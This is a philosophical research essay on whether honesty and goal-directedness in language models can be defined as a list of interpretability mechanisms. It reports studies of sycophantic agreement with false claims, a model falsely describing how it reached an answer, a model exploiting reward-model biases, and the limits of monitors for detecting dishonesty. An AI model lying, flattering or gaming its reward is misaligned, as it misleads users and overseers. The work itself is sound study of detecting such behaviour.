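# Defining honesty and goal-directedness in AI models by the disjunction of mechanisms that realize them

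## Model properties and the mechanisms that realize them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. Much of the work concerns narrow tasks, such as completing a sentence about a state capital. Many researchers also hope to determine from a model's internals whether it is honest or pursues goals. These are model-level properties, which people ascribe to the whole model and which no single part has. Several different mechanisms might produce the same honest or dishonest behaviour, which makes these properties hard to define by mechanism. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s about a similar problem with defining pain by what happens in the brain. One possible answer is to identify the property with a list of alternatives, so that being honest would be having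 mechanism 1, or mechanism 2, or any of the others.

Suppose a user tells two language models that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and both agree in identical words. The first, the misreporting model, has internal activity that differs detectably between this claim and a true one, but a later stage of processing produces agreement anyway. The second, the indifferent model, has learned to produce whatever the user seems to want, and the truth of the claim doesn't affect its internal activity.

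Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, uses the same example and tests which description fits real systems. Across twelve openly downloadable models from five companies, the evidence favoured misreporting. For facts this simple, the indifferent model is therefore closer to a thought experiment. Indifference is easier to find where a model has no answer to misreport, such as when someone asks it for a cosine it cannot compute. Pandey uses "lying" only to mean that a model has an internal signal separating true statements from false ones, and makes no claim about intent.

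### What researchers look at inside a network

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces the next token. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input on the way to an output. The activations at any one layer of the network form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

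Some directions in that space correspond to something a person can name. Pandey's recipe for a "sycophancy direction" uses 200 pairs of prompts that share a template, one with a user who states a wrong opinion and one with a user who states a correct opinion. Subtracting the activations within each pair and averaging gives the direction:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

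Here $a_i^{+}$ denotes the activations on the wrong-opinion prompt of pair $i$, $a_i^{-}$ those on its partner, and $N$ the number of pairs. A feature is an interpretable property that a network encodes. Single neurons are a poor guide to features because one neuron often helps encode several. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats this overlap, called polysemanticity, as a major obstacle. A circuit is a small set of connected components that together perform a task. These components are often attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

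A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. Probes can miss a signal that exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. The probes transferred well from one kind to another but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single probe trained on all the domains together, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them, so the earlier failure did not mean that a general signal was absent.

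A probe can also mislead by finding a signal that the network never uses. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes detect correlations, which may play no causal role in the output. To check whether a signal does, researchers can ablate a component (remove its contribution), patch it (copy in its activations from a different run), or steer the model (add a direction to its activations). When Ying and colleagues steered along truth directions specific to one domain, the model became more confident in correct answers. Steering along the domain-general direction made performance slightly worse. The signal that generalizes best across domains may therefore contribute little to the model's answers.

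Pandey's ablation experiment gives a cleaner causal result. Silencing a small set of heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements moved only from 69% to 70%. Those heads were suppressing deference, and the model's ability to judge the statements must have relied on something else, since it survived without them.

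### Behaviour, algorithm and weights

One can describe the same neural network at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrates it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it follows a procedure for adding, such as starting with the least significant digit and carrying. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or silicon. For a neural network, the three levels are its behaviour, the algorithm it runs, and the weights and circuits that carry out the algorithm.

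The same behaviour can come from different algorithms. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only after the network had learned it.

A single answer can even come from two mechanisms at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their attribution graph, a partial map of how features influence one another on one prompt, contained a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead,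 the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses the intermediate step. They also found a shortcut that ran in parallel with this route. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

A mechanism here is a set of parts of a system whose organized activities produce a given behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, as a firing neuron contains ion channels, and that no level is the only one that counts as a mechanism. For example, two networks with different weights could both name the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas and then Austin. They use the same mechanism if we compare their algorithms, but different ones if we compare their weights.

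### Functional properties and Putnam's octopus

A functional property is one that a thing has because of what it does with inputs, outputs and other states, regardless of what it is made of. The stock example is being a mousetrap. A spring-loaded bar and a box with a trapdoor both qualify because both take in free mice and yield caught ones. A realizer of a functional property is a mechanism or internal state whose presence in a given system is enough for that system to have the property. The spring-loaded bar and the trapdoor are both realizers of being a mousetrap. A property with several possible realizers is called multiply realizable.

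*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies the idea to neural networks and allows a functional description to specify the algorithm as well as the inputs and outputs. If the description includes the algorithm, two networks that add by different methods have different functional properties, and each property has fewer realizers than one defined by inputs and outputs alone.

Hilary Putnam introduced multiple realizability to the philosophy of mind. In *The nature of mental states* (1975), a reprint of a 1967 paper, he argued against the theory that pain is a brain state. He said its defenders must identify a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether it has the brain of a mammal, a reptile or an octopus, and that no physically possible creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist. Octopus and mammal eyes evolved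 separately into almost identical structures, and the same might have happened with pain. But the theory covers every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute it, and he thought it overwhelmingly likely that hunger, at least, has different physical correlates in octopuses and mammals.

He himself proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He described it with a table of probabilities. For each state and set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability that the organism will move to a particular next state and produce particular movements. Brains that are physically very different can satisfy the same table.

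The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* puts Putnam's argument into two premises. The first is that some mental kinds are multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds. The second is that a mental kind realizable in this way is not identical to any one of those physical kinds. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The words "any one" leave open the possibility that pain is identical to a disjunction of physical states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives an example in which pain goes with c-fibre firing in Alexander and with q-fibre firing in Madeleine. Identity requires two things to coincide in every possible case, as having a mass of one kilogram coincides with having a mass of 2.2 pounds. Madeleine has pain without c-fibre firing, so pain is not c-fibre firing, and Alexander's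 case rules out q-fibre firing in the same way. Neither case counts against the claim that pain is c-fibre-or-q-fibre firing. Putnam anticipated this reply and dismissed it in one sentence, writing that a brain-state theorist could define the disjunction of two states as a single physical state, but "this does not have to be taken seriously." He called the move ad hoc and offered no further argument there.

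### Provisional definitions of honesty and goal-directedness

Listing the mechanisms that produce honesty first requires a working definition of honesty. A model is honest to the extent that it asserts things because it represents them as true, even when something in the situation favours saying otherwise. A model that sincerely reports a false belief is therefore honest but inaccurate.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) elicits what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest, which supports separating honesty from accuracy. The pressures listed in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) include requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and chances to reinforce an earlier lie.

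Both models in the Sydney case fail the definition, but on different parts of it. The misreporting model asserts something that disagrees with what it represents as true. The indifferent model fails the "because" clause, and would fail it even if the user had correctly named Canberra, since its answer would then be right only because the user happened to be right. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this contrast with the correlation $r$, over many statements, between the probability $p$ that a model gives to a statement and its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. A value near +1 indicates sincerity, a value near −1 indicates systematic lying, and a value near 0 means that the model's claims have little correlation with its beliefs. The paper's index of indifference is $1 - |r|$, so a consistent liar scores as low as a sincere speaker. Some care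 is needed in interpreting $p$, because it comes from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which are also behaviour and not a direct reading of an internal state.

The working definition also depends on what "represents as true" means. Williams and colleagues report an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that information inside a network counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce appropriate behaviour. Fuller definitions of lying add conditions, such as making a genuine assertion, but the working definition is enough to start comparing mechanisms.

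Goal-directedness needs a definition that does not presuppose human-style desires. A model is goal-directed to the extent that it selects outputs because they lead towards some outcome, and would select different outputs if those led there instead. Formal measures of goal-directedness exist, but an example from Lindsey and colleagues illustrates the definition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active at the line break before the second line, and altering them there changed how that line ended. The goal lasted for one line, and such planning features appeared in only about half of the poems studied.

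The other case is a model that researchers trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The model then catered to other biases that it had not been trained to exploit, for instance by adding a rhyme about the task to a requested poem. Suppressing features related to those biases cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. This model has something like a standing aim, and its mechanism looks quite different from the brief plan for a rhyme.

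### This lie and this model

"The model lied" describes a single occurrence in one conversation. "The model is honest" describes a disposition, which is what the model would do across a range of situations, including many that never arise. A largely honest model can still tell a lie, and most of what a dishonest model says is true.

The distinction between dispositions and occurrences matters because most interpretability methods begin with occurrences. An attribution graph maps activations for a single prompt, and these exist only while the network processes that prompt. A disposition has to rest on something that persists between conversations, which in a network with fixed weights can only be the weights and any instructions the operator always supplies. Finding the mechanism of one lie is therefore not enough to explain what makes a model dishonest. Pandey's results include a case where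 a disposition changed a great deal but a component involved in individual occurrences survived. When Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B by further training, sycophancy fell tenfold, but the heads that the model shares between sycophancy and lying were still there.

### Three scopes of multiple realization

The claim that many different mechanisms realize honesty or dishonesty could be about one model on different occasions, the models that now exist, or every model that could exist. The evidence differs sharply among these three cases.

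Lindsey and colleagues documented examples within one model by comparing cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its reasoning for a math problem. Asked for the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation it described. Asked for the cosine of 23423, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the researchers' attribution graph showed no sign of any calculation. Given the same cosine along with a user's suggested answer, it worked backwards from the suggestion to find intermediate steps that led to it. The model misdescribed how it got its answer in both cosine cases, but it guessed in the first and worked backwards in the second. The researchers add that computation their method could not detect may have shaped the guess, and that the examples are somewhat artificial. Philosophers had anticipated that one individual might realize the same property in different ways. The Stanford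 Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Terence Horgan's 1993 remark that "multiple realizability might well begin at home", perhaps even in one person at one moment.

The evidence from existing models is mixed. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions have a more unified representation in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B. Pandey found more uniformity across twelve models. In each, 40% to 87% of the heads most important for sycophancy were also among the most important for judging false statements. All twelve are transformers, however, so their agreement is weak evidence about systems with a different design.

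No experiment can survey all possible models. At this scope, the question is about realizability, so the mere possibility of another realizer counts. Putnam's successors gave silicon androids and Martians made of green slime as examples. A strict identity claim has to hold at this scope, because identical properties coincide in every possible case. An engineer who wants to monitor one deployed model can ignore such hypothetical realizers, but has good reason to worry about a second mechanism in that model.

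### The disjunctive schema

Let $F$ be a functional property such as honesty, and let $M_1, M_2, \dots, M_n$ be the properties of having each of its realizers. Disjunctive identification is the claim that

$$F = M_1 \lor M_2 \lor \dots \lor M_n$$

where "∨" means "or". If the claim is true, then necessarily, for every system $x$,

$$Fx \leftrightarrow (M_1x \lor M_2x \lor \dots \lor M_nx)$$

which says that $x$ has the property exactly when it has at least one mechanism on the list. One can weaken this second formula by letting $x$ range only over existing models, or only over occasions in one model. The weaker versions are easier to test, but they do not establish identity. Every animal with a heart might also have kidneys, and having a heart would still be a different thing from having kidneys.

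Whether a model property is identical to the disjunction of mechanisms that realize it depends on whether a disjunction of unrelated mechanisms counts as a property, and on whether the list of mechanisms could ever be complete, since nobody knows what future architectures will contain. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim preferred to replace the general identity with local ones, each specific to one type of structure.

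Identifying a property with a disjunction of mechanisms could be correct but useless. Suppose engineers build a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a model agrees with the user while its internal "this is wrong" signal is active. The monitor would catch the misreporting model but miss the indifferent model, which has no such signal, and months of testing on misreporting models would not reveal this gap. If the mechanisms in a disjunction share only the behaviour they produce, it is unclear what anyone gains by joining them with "or".

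Experiments leave some choice about which mechanisms go on the list. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that several different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour of a network, that one circuit can have several interpretations, and that several algorithms can pass tests of causal abstraction, which check whether the variables of a simple algorithm match parts of the network under intervention. Two careful teams could therefore study the same model and list different mechanisms. The list also depends on how researchers define the property. Two researchers may agree on every measurement of a model that is indifferent to truth and still disagree about whether its mechanism belongs on the list for dishonesty. It does if any disregard for truth counts as dishonest, but not if a model must contradict what it represents as true.

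## Identifying a property with the disjunction of its realizers

Philosophers first argued about such lists in a debate over how one science reduces to another.

### Bridge laws

The standard account of reduction comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. One theory reduces to a more basic theory when its laws follow from the basic theory's laws together with some extra premises that link the two vocabularies. Philosophers call these premises bridge laws. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, set out the scheme in symbols. Take a law of a special science, such as psychology or economics, on which anything that is $F$ brings about something that is $G$:

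$$Fx \to Gx$$

Reducing this law takes two bridge laws and one law of the more basic science, whose own predicates are $M$ and $N$:

$$Fx \leftrightarrow Mx \qquad Gx \leftrightarrow Nx \qquad Mx \to Nx$$

Anything that is $F$ is also $M$, so it causes something that is $N$, and whatever is $N$ is also $G$. Temperature in an ideal gas is the usual example of success, because mean kinetic energy can replace it in the laws.

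The same scheme would apply to AI models. Suppose researchers noticed that models that agree with false claims also overpraise their users' work. To reduce this regularity to circuits, they would need a circuit that is present exactly when a model agrees with false claims, another that is present exactly when it overpraises, and evidence that the agreement circuit activates the praise circuit.

Multiple realizability blocks the first step of the derivation. If $F$ has a second realizer, some things are $F$ without being $M$, so nothing about $M$ follows from their being $F$. Only the other half of the bridge law still holds, that anything with $M$ is $F$. *Multiple Realizability* (Endicott, 2005) gives an example from vision. Hubel-Wiesel cells in the visual system become active when an edge is in view. Computer vision systems also detect edges but have no such cells, so the cells are sufficient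 for edge detection but not necessary.

Fodor's example is money. Gresham's law holds that bad money drives out good, and it applies to exchanges of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description that covered all of these would be what Fodor calls "wildly disjunctive". It would also have to cover every system of money that could exist, since a bridge law must hold in possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor allows that an immortal observer might compile a complete list after history ended, but that list would only record what had happened to serve as money.

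### The disjunctive reply

A defender of reduction can answer by putting the whole list into the bridge law. Jaworski calls this reply the "disjunctive move" in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, and notes that its opponents are very confident that it fails but often argue for this poorly. If $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ are all the realizers that $F$ could have, then something is $F$ if and only if it has one of the three. The derivation can now start again, but instead of the single law $Mx \to Nx$, it needs three laws from the basic science, one for each mechanism, and researchers would have to establish each of them separately.

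The original argument against reduction depends on whether the disjunction counts as a physical property. Endicott says a property varies "deeply" if it has at least two alternative physical bases and no single physical property accompanies it in every case as a matter of law. If disjunctions count as physical properties, nothing varies deeply, because the disjunction of all the bases always accompanies the property. Otherwise, many properties vary deeply and the argument stands.

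### Fodor's kinds and Kim's charge of circularity

Fodor objects to the disjunction because he thinks bridge laws have to link kinds to kinds. By a kind he means, roughly, a grouping that a science has laws about. Many true descriptions don't pick out kinds. For example, many events consist of something being carried to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has laws about such events. Fodor thinks a disjunction of wampum, paper and ink is very unlikely to be a kind in physics.

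Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, asks why a reduction needs kinds on both sides. He sees no obvious reason why whatever $F$ is identified with must have a law of its own in the basic science. He then constructs an answer on Fodor's behalf. Let $Q$ be the disjunction of $F$'s realizers. If $F$ is $Q$, the law that $F$ brings about $G$ becomes the claim that $Q$ brings about $G$, which is not a law because $Q$ is not a kind. The special science would therefore lose its law. But the reason for denying that $Q$ is a kind is that it doesn't appear in laws, and "$Q$ brings about $G$" is one of the laws it supposedly can't appear in. Kim says that this "smacks of circularity" and asks for an independent reason to exclude $Q$.

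The charge of circularity is fair, but Fodor had already admitted part of it. He wrote of the notions of law and kind, "I don't know how to break out of this circle", and offered his argument as a judgment about how the world is likely to turn out, not as a proof. Still, because of the circularity, nobody can dismiss a disjunction of mechanisms just by calling it heterogeneous.

Kim thinks there is an independent reason to deny that the disjunction is a respectable kind, which is that evidence about one realizer may not carry over to another. This makes it difficult for Fodor to hold that pain is a respectable kind and the disjunction of its realizers is not, since by law the two apply to exactly the same creatures. Whatever stops evidence from carrying over from one realizer to another would seem to stop it from carrying over between instances of pain with different realizers.

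### Kim's identity argument

Kim also has an argument for the disjunction that doesn't depend on what reduction requires. He directs it at functionalists who think pain is a second-order property, the property of having some other property that fills a certain role. In the notation used here, the argument goes as follows.

1. To have $F$ is to have some property that fits a specification $H$, which describes typical inputs, outputs and connections to other internal states.
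2. The properties that fit $H$ are $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, and there are no others.
3. The property of having a property is just that property, as having redness is just being red. In the same way, the property of having one of several properties is just their disjunction.
4. Therefore $F$ is the property $M_1 \lor M_2 \lor M_3$.

If the argument works, a functionalist can't condemn the disjunction and keep $F$, because they are the same property under two descriptions.

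Premise 1 takes $F$ to be a role. This fits the working definition of honesty, which leaves open how a model comes to assert what it represents as true. One could instead take $F$ to be whatever occupies the role, as "the night guard" names the person doing the job tonight rather than the job itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis and David Armstrong both held that "pain" works this way. On their view, people introduced the word for whatever is typically caused by pinpricks and burns and typically causes wincing, and science then found out what that is. If "dishonesty" worked the same way, in the misreporting model of the Sydney example it would refer to the late stage of processing that turns a detected falsehood into agreement, and in the indifferent model it would refer to something else. Premise 1 would then be false, and there would be no general property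 of dishonesty to identify with a disjunction.

Premise 2 has a hidden problem about possible cases. Suppose a flag is red and white. Today, something has one of the flag's colours exactly when it is red or white. But having one of the flag's colours is not the same property as being red or white, because someone could redesign the flag in green. Kim's argument would fail in the same way if different properties could have fit $H$.

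This is a practical worry for neural networks. A direction in activation space that makes one model agree with its user might do nothing in another model, where later layers don't respond to it. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker distinguishes between core and total realizers. The core realizer is the particular state that corresponds to the property, and the total realizer also includes whatever else in the system that state needs to play its role. Only total realizers suffice for $F$ wherever they occur, so the entries on the list have to be total realizers. This repairs premise 2 but makes the entries much longer. For example, an entry containing the attention heads that Pandey silenced in Gemma-2-2B also has to include enough of the rest of the model for those heads to have their effect.

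Someone might accept the first two premises but deny the identity by arguing that two properties can coincide in every possible case and still be distinct. A closed figure with straight sides necessarily has three sides if and only if it has three angles, yet having three sides and having three angles seem to be different properties. Perhaps $F$ and the disjunction differ in the same way, since we describe $F$ by a role and the disjunction only by mechanisms.

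Kim replies that different descriptions may show only that we have two concepts, not two properties. Socrates had the concept of water and lacked the concept of H₂O, but being water and being H₂O are arguably the same property. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how finely one divides properties, and philosophers disagree about that. Their disagreement makes little difference to someone building a monitor for dishonesty, because if $F$ and the disjunction coincide in every possible case, a monitor that perfectly tracks one perfectly tracks the other.

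Premise 3 is the most doubtful. It assumes that if $M_1$ and $M_2$ are properties, then having one or the other is also a property. But elsewhere in the same paper Kim denies that this follows, though he allows that some disjunctions of properties may be properties.

Kim therefore ends with a choice between accepting disjunctive kinds, with pain as one of them, and holding that "pain" expresses a useful concept that does not pick out any single property. The second option is less drastic than it sounds. Kim compares pain with tables, which plainly exist even though no science has laws about tables as such. He calls both options troubling and recommends neither.

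### Lists without an end

Nobody can be sure that a list of mechanisms written today is complete. Kim thinks this doesn't affect the metaphysics. An infinite list gives an infinite disjunction, and if the list is open-ended, "that's all right, too". One can also replace the disjunction with a set of properties and talk about having a property in the set.

He is right that a property can exist without anyone being able to list its realizers. But a definition also has to determine which new cases count. Suppose a research team defines dishonesty as having mechanism 1, or mechanism 2, or any other mechanism of that sort, and then someone builds a model with a new design. To decide whether the new model's mechanism belongs on the list, the team has to go back to the functional definition and ask whether the mechanism makes the model assert things that the model represents as false. The mechanisms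 already on the list don't settle this unless the new one resembles them in some way that the team specified in advance. An open-ended disjunction therefore depends on the functional definition to determine its members, so it cannot replace the definition it was supposed to analyse.

A closed list avoids this problem but may turn out to be false. If we define dishonesty as mechanism 1 or mechanism 2 and nothing else, a model that lies through a third mechanism refutes the definition, just as the octopus was supposed to refute the theory that pain is a single brain state.

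### Armstrong's arguments and the replies

Armstrong argued against disjunctive properties in several works between 1978 and 1997, and Meinertsen (2020) defends that position in *Against Disjunctive Properties*. The dispute concerns sparse properties, the relatively few that mark real divisions in nature, rather than abundant properties, which include one for every possible predicate. Meinertsen accepts that being red-or-green is an abundant property and denies only that it is a sparse one.

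Armstrong's main argument starts from the idea that a genuine property is the same thing in each of its instances. Suppose one object has a certain charge but lacks a certain mass, and another has the mass but lacks the charge. Both satisfy the predicate "has the charge or has the mass", but Armstrong thought it absurd to conclude that they are therefore alike in some respect. He also complained that anyone can produce disjunctive properties without investigating the world, whereas it takes science to discover real ones. Finally, he argued that the disjunction has no causal powers beyond those of its members.

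Meinertsen grants that the complaint about easy production begs the question against the view that properties produced in this way can be real. His own argument is that whatever makes it true that an object is charged also makes it true that the object is charged or massive, so we don't need to suppose that the world contains a disjunctive property as well. But he concedes that this reasoning would eliminate conjunctive properties too, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use it against a list of mechanisms. To have a circuit is to have one component and another, connected in a certain way, so an argument that eliminates conjunctive properties threatens the individual mechanisms as well as their disjunction.

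In 2003, Louise Antony replied to Armstrong's main argument with an example about cattle. "Cow or bull" is a disjunctive phrase in English, but a language could easily have a single word for both, and the animals would be no different. Cows and bulls belong to the same species, so according to Antony, the instances of a disjunction can have something real in common. Meinertsen answers that Armstrong was discussing disjunctions of simple and distinct properties. Being a cow and being a bull are not distinct in the required sense, because both involve being a domesticated bovine.

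This answer protects Armstrong's argument by limiting it to disjunctions whose members have nothing in common. The word "or" doesn't tell us whether a disjunction is of that type. Kim similarly writes that properties are not inherently disjunctive, any more than classes are inherently unions. So the metaphysical arguments can't settle whether the mechanisms of dishonesty form a real property. The misreporting model and the indifferent model are like the cow and the bull if they share some internal feature that also produces their false agreement, but closer to the objects with charge and mass if they share only the false agreement.

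Armstrong's standard is also very demanding. He thought that if we find genuine properties anywhere, it will be in fundamental physics. Honesty would fail that test even if it had only one mechanism. Being a planet would fail it too. Endicott uses being a planet as an example of a property with a huge number of physical realizations, since a large dense body in orbit could be made of any of a great many minerals. If having many physical bases disqualified a property, hardly any property outside physics would count as genuine.

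The subset view of realization offers a more permissive standard. *The Subset View of Realization* counts Lenny Clapp, writing in 2001, among the view's defenders, although the paper raises five problems for it. Endicott explains Shoemaker's version, in which a property's causal powers are a subset of the powers of each of its realizers. Applied to disjunctions, this suggests that a list of mechanisms would correspond to a genuine property if all the mechanisms shared some set of powers, and if having the property consisted in having those powers. Two circuits might meet this standard because each can block a detected falsehood from affecting the answer, even if only one of them also affects the model's tone.

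Molina Marchese (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and Disjunction for the Special Sciences*, defends disjunctive properties differently, by treating some of them as homeostatic property clusters. These are groups of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together, and many philosophers think biological species are examples. Molina Marchese also reports an objection that interpretability researchers should take seriously. Critics say that the observer decides which states go into the set, so the supposed property reflects the observer's methods more than the system.

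### One identity for each type of structure

In 1969, reviewing the volume that contained Putnam's paper, Lewis suggested a way to do without the long disjunction. Endicott summarizes the idea as replacing pain in general with species-specific properties such as pain in humans. Pain in humans might always accompany one type of human brain state, whatever happens in octopuses. Kim develops the suggestion by replacing species with structure types, since even members of one species may differ too much. For a structure type $S$, the bridge law becomes

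$$Sx \to (Fx \leftrightarrow M_Sx)$$

where $M_S$ is the realizer of $F$ in systems with that structure. A psychology that holds of humans, reptiles and Martians would reduce three times, to three different physiologies.

For AI, $S$ could be an architecture, a family of models or a single set of trained weights. A single set of weights suits Kim's proposal better than anything in biology does. Kim worries that individual humans, who he says are probably less alike than cars of the same Chevrolet model, may differ so much that each needs a separate reduction. Copies of a language model with identical weights differ even less than the cars do. A researcher who finds the realizer of sycophancy in one copy has found it in every copy, as long as they run the same way.

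Further training changes the weights, so each round could create a new structure type. In Pandey's two versions of Llama, the shared heads remained after the update even though most of the sycophancy disappeared. A local identity that equated sycophancy with having those heads would therefore have fit the updated model poorly.

Local identities don't remove the disjunction when one system has several mechanisms for the same property. Kim acknowledges this and allows $M_S$ itself to be a disjunction. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which guessed the value of a cosine on one occasion and worked backwards from the user's answer on another, would need such a disjunction. It would be shorter than one that covers every possible model, and researchers could investigate it directly because all the mechanisms are in a single network they have access to.

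The philosopher Ned Block objected that local identities avoid the main question, which is what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answers that they share the pattern of inputs, outputs and internal connections in the specification $H$, and that a functionalist who believes in multiple realizability can't offer anything more. This answer is consistent, but it means that the role still supplies the general definition. If researchers identified honesty with a separate mechanism in each of a dozen models, they would still need the working definition to explain why all twelve identities are about honesty.

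### Detecting dishonesty and certifying honesty

Engineers who design a system to have a psychological property need to control both when the property is present and when it is absent. Kim therefore argues that they need more than a realizer that suffices for the property. Within a given type of system, they need a physical condition that is also necessary, even if that condition is a disjunction. The same requirement creates an asymmetry in checking whether a model is honest.

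Suppose that dishonesty, $D$, has exactly three realizers:

$$D = D_1 \lor D_2 \lor D_3$$

Then a model is free of dishonesty only if it lacks all three:

$$\neg D \leftrightarrow (\neg D_1 \land \neg D_2 \land \neg D_3)$$

An investigator who finds $D_1$ in a model has shown that the model is dishonest, without testing for $D_2$ or $D_3$ or even knowing that they exist. But to show that a model is not dishonest, the investigator has to rule out all three mechanisms and know that there isn't a fourth.

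Suppose that of 100 models, 70 are honest, 20 are dishonest through mechanisms on the list, and 10 are dishonest through a mechanism that nobody has discovered. Perfect tests for the listed mechanisms would catch all 20 models that have them. Of the 80 models that pass, 70 (87.5%) are honest. Improving the existing tests can't raise that figure, because the remaining errors all come from the gap in the list. However, every model that fails a test is dishonest, no matter how many mechanisms are still undiscovered.

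Real tests also produce false positives, and a longer list produces more of them. If each test wrongly flags 5% of honest models and the errors are independent, three tests will together flag about 14% of honest models and ten will flag about 40%. To keep that rate down, an investigator who adds entries to make the list more complete has to require stronger evidence from each test, which will then miss more of the mechanisms it was meant to find.

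The equation assumes that each $D_i$ realizes dishonesty, so that its presence is enough to make the model dishonest. A component that sometimes contributes to a lie does not meet this condition. For example, finding the shared heads in the newer Llama model shows at most that the model has some of the machinery for dishonesty. Detecting dishonesty is easier than certifying honesty, but it still takes causal experiments to show that the mechanism controls what the model asserts across a range of situations.

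Honesty also requires more than the absence of dishonesty. A program that never asserts anything has none of the $D$ mechanisms, but it would be odd to call it honest. Defining honesty by its own realizers, as $H_1 \lor H_2$, would not remove the asymmetry, because finding $H_1$ alone would not certify the model. A route from what a model represents as true to what it asserts can exist alongside another route that sometimes overrides it. Lindsey and colleagues found two routes working in parallel even when Claude 3.5 Haiku was only naming the capital of Texas. $H_1$ would be sufficient for honesty only if it included the condition that nothing else in the network overrides it. To verify that condition, the investigator would have to search for the same unknown mechanisms as before.

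Certifying that a model is not dishonest would be easier if every possible mechanism of dishonesty required some component $C$. An investigator could then rule out dishonesty in a model that lacks $C$ without listing the mechanisms. Misreporting does have a requirement like this, because a model can't contradict what it represents as true about a subject if it represents nothing about that subject. However, it is hard to establish that a representation is missing, since a probe can fail to detect one that exists, as the narrow probes of Ying and colleagues did. And if indifference to the truth also counts as dishonesty, a model could be dishonest precisely because it doesn't represent the facts.

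## Whether findings about one realizer carry over to another

Suppose researchers study a thousand lies that a model tells through mechanism A and find the same internal signal in all of them. If the model tells other lies through mechanism B, the thousand cases may be no evidence about whether the signal accompanies those lies too. This possibility is Kim's main reason for denying that a list of unrelated mechanisms forms a kind.

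### Grue and projectibility

A property is projectible when observed instances of it support predictions about unobserved ones. Some true generalizations don't require projectible properties, such as Kim's example "All the coins in my pockets are copper", which he can verify by checking every coin. Nobody can check every piece of copper in the universe, so a law about copper is useful only if the pieces people have examined are evidence about the others.

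The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that a generalization can fit all the evidence and still not be projectible. In one version, something is grue if people discover it before the year 2000 and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald discovered before 2000 was green and therefore also grue, so in 1999 the evidence fitted "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The first generalization implied that emeralds discovered after 1999 would be green, and the second implied that they would be blue, which nobody would have expected.

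Goodman noticed that the definition of grue needs an "or" only if one starts with the words "green" and "blue", so the "or" is a poor explanation of what is wrong with grue. Call something bleen if it is blue and discovered before 2000, or green and not discovered before then. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need an "or" to define green things, as those that are grue and discovered before 2000, or bleen and not discovered before then.

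Every honest answer a model gives during testing fits both the hypothesis that it is honest and the hypothesis that it is honest only during testing. To prefer the first hypothesis, testers need a reason beyond the answers themselves, such as evidence that the model can't tell tests from ordinary use.

### Jadeite and nephrite

Kim's main example is jade, which can be either of two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. If people had examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, "Jade is green" would look like a law. It would even support claims about merely possible cases, since if a certain stone were jade, it would be jadeite or nephrite, and green either way.

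Suppose the records later show that every sample was jadeite. Each sample is still a positive instance of "jade is green", since it was jade and was green. But according to Kim, the samples are no evidence about nephrite. The apparent law combines a claim about jadeite with a claim about nephrite, and all the evidence is for the first. He explains that a mineral's microstructure determines many of its other properties, so minerals with different microstructures may differ in those properties.

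Kim also gives a general proof that if every disjunction were projectible, researchers could confirm claims about things they had never observed.

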